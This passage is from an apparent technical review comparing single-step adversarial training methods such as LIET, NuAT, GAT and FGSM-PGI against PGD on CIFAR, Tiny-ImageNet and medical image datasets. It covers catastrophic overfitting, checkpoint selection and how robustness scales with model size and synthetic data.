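FGSM-PGI starts each attack from gradient information saved during earlier training, and FGSM-RS-CS adds a constraint to FGSM-RS that smooths convergence.

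Pan and Yao conclude that good single-step methods can match or surpass PGD training. Single-step methods beat plain PGD by more than five points, but the right comparison is with PGD plus weight averaging. Pan and Yao describe averaging as applying to every method, yet their table lists PGD both with and without it, and averaging adds six points. Plain PGD also does worse in this benchmark than in other tests of the same architecture; Wang and colleagues, for example, got 46.74% without averaging.

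No single-step method beats PGD with averaged weights on CIFAR-10, but three come within about half a point. NuAT is 0.39 points behind, or 39 test images, and takes 42% as long. GAT is 1.3 points less robust than PGD but 2.7 points more accurate on clean images, which some users would prefer.

The ranking also depends on the attack, and testing with PGD alone would rank LIET and SSAT too high. Under PGD-50, LIET leads averaged PGD by 55.97% to 54.17%, but it falls behind under AutoAttack. SSAT, the method from Kim's group that trains on the nearest misclassified point along the FGSM direction, drops from 51.46% under PGD-50 to 38.33% under AutoAttack.

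### LIET

LIET, the strongest single-step method on all three datasets, is by Pan, who also led the benchmark. *Mitigating Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training via Label Information Elimination* introduced it in 2025. The method is based on the idea that a collapsed network predicts the label from the perturbation. The paper reports that a perturbation made for a class on one image can make other images more likely to be classified as that class.

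LIET tries to capture the transferable pattern and stop the network from using it:

1. For each class c, compute an FGSM perturbation on a plain grey image, as if c were its label. Call this v_c. On CIFAR-10, refresh these patterns every ten batches.
2. For a batch of training images, either add each image's class pattern or subtract it, with equal probability. Replace some of the pattern's entries with random noise.
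3. Compute the input gradient at this starting point, move every pixel by ε along its sign, and clip the result to the budget.
4. Update the weights on the adversarial loss plus a penalty on the difference between the clean and attacked predictions.

A grey image contains no object, so its perturbation should consist mostly of what the network associates with the class in general. The random sign makes the pattern cancel on average, so it is no longer a simple clue to the label. LIET also uses non-uniform label smoothing, which distributes part of the target probability unevenly among the classes. It has no clean loss, and the clean image enters training only through the penalty.

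The transfer result supports the view that a collapsed network uses a class signal, as the backdoor account of the collapse predicts. But in the paper's experiments with grey images, the effect was clear at 16/255 and close to chance at 8/255. The effect therefore doesn't explain why LIET does well in the benchmark, where the budget is 8/255. The varied starting points and the penalty may account for most of its performance there.

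### More classes

Pan and Yao write that the ranking of methods is broadly the same on all three datasets. For the two methods with a clean loss, GAT and NuAT, it is not:

| Training | CIFAR-100, clean | CIFAR-100, AutoAttack | Tiny-ImageNet, clean | Tiny-ImageNet, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 39.50% | 16.62% | 39.99% | 14.87% |
| FGSM-RS | 49.00% | 21.42% | 43.91% | 16.33% |
| N-FGSM | 53.22% | 24.86% | 47.50% | 18.79% |
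| FGSM-RS-CS | 54.79% | 26.20% | 43.63% | 18.74% |
| GAT | 65.52% | 22.06% | 57.33% | 11.33% |
| FGSM-PGI | 56.61% | 26.29% | 47.89% | 19.55% |
| LIET | 50.47% | 26.64% | 44.80% | 19.88% |
| NuAT | 52.63% | 14.41% | 26.63% | 10.20% |
| PGD | 59.11% | 21.44% | 51.37% | 17.04% |
| PGD, averaged weights | 57.62% | 26.90% | 48.07% | 19.77% |

NuAT is the best single-step method on CIFAR-10 but one of the worst on both harder datasets, below even plain FGSM. This is probably because of its penalty weight. Pan's own method, which also uses the nuclear norm, had 7.80% robust accuracy on Tiny-ImageNet with the CIFAR-10 weight of 4 and 20.47% with a weight of 1. In the earlier LIET experiments, NuAT reached 19.55% on Tiny-ImageNet with the same architecture, almost twice the benchmark figure. The benchmark result is therefore poor evidence against NuAT, but it does show that the method has to be tuned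 for new data.

GAT fails differently, with clean accuracy far above that of averaged PGD and robustness far below it, as if training had given the clean loss too much weight. One likely reason is that GAT penalises squared differences between probabilities. With 100 or 200 classes, a network tends to spread its probability more thinly, so the differences shrink and their squares shrink even more, while the clean loss does not shrink in the same way. If so, GAT too would need a different penalty weight for each dataset, and its low robustness would not be a general consequence of including a clean loss.

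LIET's results are less impressive when clean accuracy is also considered. On CIFAR-100, it is 0.26 points less robust than averaged PGD and seven points less accurate on clean images. On Tiny-ImageNet, it is 0.11 points more robust, which is within the variation between runs, and three points less accurate. FGSM-PGI comes closer to matching PGD on both robustness and clean accuracy. On Tiny-ImageNet, it is within 0.25 points of PGD on each and takes 39% of the time, but it uses 18.6 GB of GPU memory compared with PGD's 4.6 GB. GradAlign no longer saves time at this image size, taking 26% longer than PGD.

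Pan's later method is the only one that beats averaged PGD under AutoAttack on both harder datasets. It reaches 27.15% on CIFAR-100 and 20.47% on Tiny-ImageNet, leads of 0.25 and 0.70 points, in about half of PGD's training time. It combines a clean loss with both the GAT-style and NuAT-style penalties. Pan set the penalty weights for each dataset after small sweeps but took all the rival results unchanged from the benchmark, so part of the lead may come from tuning.

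He also checked whether the methods protect the same images. Which of 500 held-out images survived AutoAttack was similar across 16 healthy networks, with an average rank correlation of 0.82. How easy an image was to classify without an attack predicted survival almost as well, at 0.79. These results show no sign that single-step training, when it works, gives a different kind of robustness.

### Collapses that the results hide

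Plain FGSM training usually ends with no robustness to multi-step attacks, so its 37.28% in the benchmark needs explaining. Pan checked the training logs and found that the current weights collapsed in 11 of 63 CIFAR-10 runs. The averaged weights stayed robust until the end in seven of those runs and collapsed 6 to 24 epochs later in the other four. On CIFAR-100, the current weights collapsed in nine runs, and the average eventually collapsed too in all of them. When the average collapses, picking the best checkpoint returns a network from before the failure.

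This is a fair measure of what a careful user can get, because anyone can keep an average and a validation set. But it measures reliability badly, since a method that collapses in every run can still get a respectable score with a small standard deviation, as plain FGSM does.

Selecting checkpoints by PGD-10 can also keep a network that isn't robust. For ELLE, which penalises curvature of the loss, the AutoAttack results are consistent with two runs near 47% and one near 3%. The same three networks averaged 50.74% under PGD-10, with a standard deviation of only 3.46, so a network with masked gradients must have passed the validation test. The experiments for LIET also picked checkpoints by PGD-10, and the chosen FGSM networks averaged 38.66% under PGD-10 and 0.00% under AutoAttack. The same training method thus scores 37% or 0%, depending on details of the setup that the table of results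 doesn't show.

The benchmark also gives methods the same number of epochs but not the same amount of computation. LIET finishes in 37% of PGD's time, and nobody used the time saved to train it for longer or to train a larger network. The benchmark also omits two-step PGD, which beat GradAlign with about half the computation in Andriushchenko and Flammarion's tests. Two-step training may be the more relevant competitor for someone choosing a method.

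### Wider networks, larger budgets and medical images

The LIET experiments went beyond the benchmark's single budget and small networks. These are accuracies under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, where each figure for the wider network comes from one run:

| Training | ResNet-18, 8/255 | ResNet-18, 16/255 | WideResNet-28-10, 8/255 | WideResNet-28-10, 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM-RS | 42.82% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 7.51% |
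| N-FGSM | 47.97% | 22.50% | 50.31% | 21.66% |
| GradAlign | 47.99% | 15.43% | 50.57% | 2.95% |
| GAT | 49.39% | 3.14% | 40.39% | 0.03% |
| FGSM-PGI | 49.73% | 0.11% | 52.99% | 0.30% |
| NuAT | 50.04% | 0.13% | 52.50% | 0.12% |
| LIET | 50.01% | 25.22% | 53.15% | 23.84% |
| PGD, averaged weights | 50.26% | 25.09% | not reported | not reported |

At 8/255 the best single-step methods gain about three points from the wider network. When the budget doubles to 16/255, FGSM-PGI and NuAT lose almost all their robustness, although both were within a point of PGD at 8/255. N-FGSM ranked lower at 8/255 but keeps nearly half of its robustness at 16/255. LIET probably benefited from having separate settings for each budget.

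The wider network also changes the ranking on CIFAR-100. FGSM-PGI, one of the best methods on that dataset with a ResNet-18, falls to 1.54%, while LIET reaches 27.33% and N-FGSM 27.17%. One run can't show how often this happens, but a good score on a small network does not guarantee that a method will work on a larger one.

Teymourian and colleagues criticise the field for testing on too few datasets, and their results on medical images support this criticism. The single-step methods had not been designed around PathMNIST, a dataset of tissue images, and many of them had collapsed on it. On this dataset, PGD training reached 50.70% accuracy under AutoAttack with ten steps and 40.84% with two. The best single-step method, their own SORA, reached 35.54%, about 15 points below ten-step PGD.

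TissueMNIST, another medical collection, gives the opposite result, with N-FGSM reaching 48.15% and ten-step PGD 48.56%. How much worse single-step training does therefore depends heavily on the data and is hard to predict for a new dataset. Teymourian's group accepts that multi-step training may be the better choice where computation is not a major concern. They add that a fast method loses its purpose if extensive tuning uses up the time it was meant to save.

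### Larger models and synthetic data

These differences are all small compared with the gains from larger networks and more training data. The leading CIFAR-10 network on RobustBench has 93.68% clean accuracy and 73.71% accuracy under AutoAttack, the latter about 23 points above the best FastAT result. It is a WideResNet-94-16, with 94 layers, each 16 times the basic width, and was trained with 300 million synthetic images. *VanillaBench* (2026) counted 98 robust CIFAR-10 models on the leaderboard, all published between 2018 and 2024.

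Several groups entered networks of different sizes, so the leaderboard gives a rough idea of how much each factor adds. The rows below come from five papers. The rows with 1 million synthetic images all come from one paper, those with 100 million from another, and those with images from newer generators from a third.

| Network | Synthetic images | Clean | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| PreActResNet-18 | 1 million | 83.53% | 56.66% |
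| PreActResNet-18 | 100 million | 87.35% | 58.63% |
| WideResNet-28-10 | 1 million | 87.33% | 60.75% |
| WideResNet-28-10 | 100 million | 87.50% | 63.44% |
| WideResNet-28-10 | 20 million, newer generator | 92.44% | 67.31% |
| WideResNet-70-16 | none | 85.29% | 57.20% |
| WideResNet-70-16 | 1 million | 88.54% | 64.25% |
| WideResNet-70-16 | 100 million | 88.74% | 66.11% |
| WideResNet-70-16 | 50 million, newer generator | 93.25% | 70.69% |
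| WideResNet-94-16 | 300 million | 93.68% | 73.71% |

With the number of synthetic images fixed, moving from the 18-layer network to WideResNet-28-10 adds four to five points, and WideResNet-70-16 adds about three more. Going from 1 million images to 100 million adds two to three points. The quality of the images seems to matter more than their number, since 20 million from a newer generator beat 100 million from an older one by almost four points on the same architecture. The papers also differ in their training recipes, so these are estimates from uncontrolled comparisons.

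The pattern is similar on CIFAR-100. The RobustBench leader, a WideResNet-70-16 trained with 50 million synthetic images, reaches 42.67% accuracy under AutoAttack, while the best result under the FastAT rules is 27.15%.

Bartoldson and colleagues, who trained the leading CIFAR-10 network, also studied how robustness grows with scale. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) reports that they found robustness rises with both model and dataset size but levels off near 90%. That ceiling must be an extrapolation, because their best network reaches 73.71%. It exists partly because some attacked images no longer show their original class, and people misclassify them too. The group also found that better synthetic images make adversarial training more compute-efficient and that poor ones limit the gains from scaling.

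Pan and Yao suspect that some of the gain is not real. They argue that with hundreds of millions of generated images, the distinction between training and test data becomes less clear, and the measured robustness may be too high. This is a reason to exclude synthetic data when comparing training methods, but we can't tell from it how much of the 23-point gain is real.

Single-step training is almost absent at the scale of a 94-layer network and 300 million images. RobustBench marks three CIFAR-10 entries as focusing on fast training. They date from 2019 and 2020, use no extra data, and reach 43% to 45% accuracy under AutoAttack. The largest tests by Teymourian's group were also far smaller, using a WideResNet-28, a small vision transformer and a 100-class subset of ImageNet, on which the group ran each method only once.

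A single-step attack saves more compute in absolute terms as networks get larger and training gets longer, but the risk of collapse may grow too. Longer training made FGSM-RS collapse in the 2020 experiments by Li, Jana and colleagues, and FGSM-RS and FGSM-PGI both failed on wider networks in the LIET tests. More varied training images might reduce that risk by making it harder for the network to fit a few attacked points, but nobody seems to have tested this.

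A sensible first test would use a WideResNet-28-10 with 20 million synthetic images, for which a multi-step result of 67.31% already exists. Training the same network on the same images with N-FGSM or LIET, and with two-step PGD as a control, would show whether the half-point gap seen on small networks remains small on this larger one.
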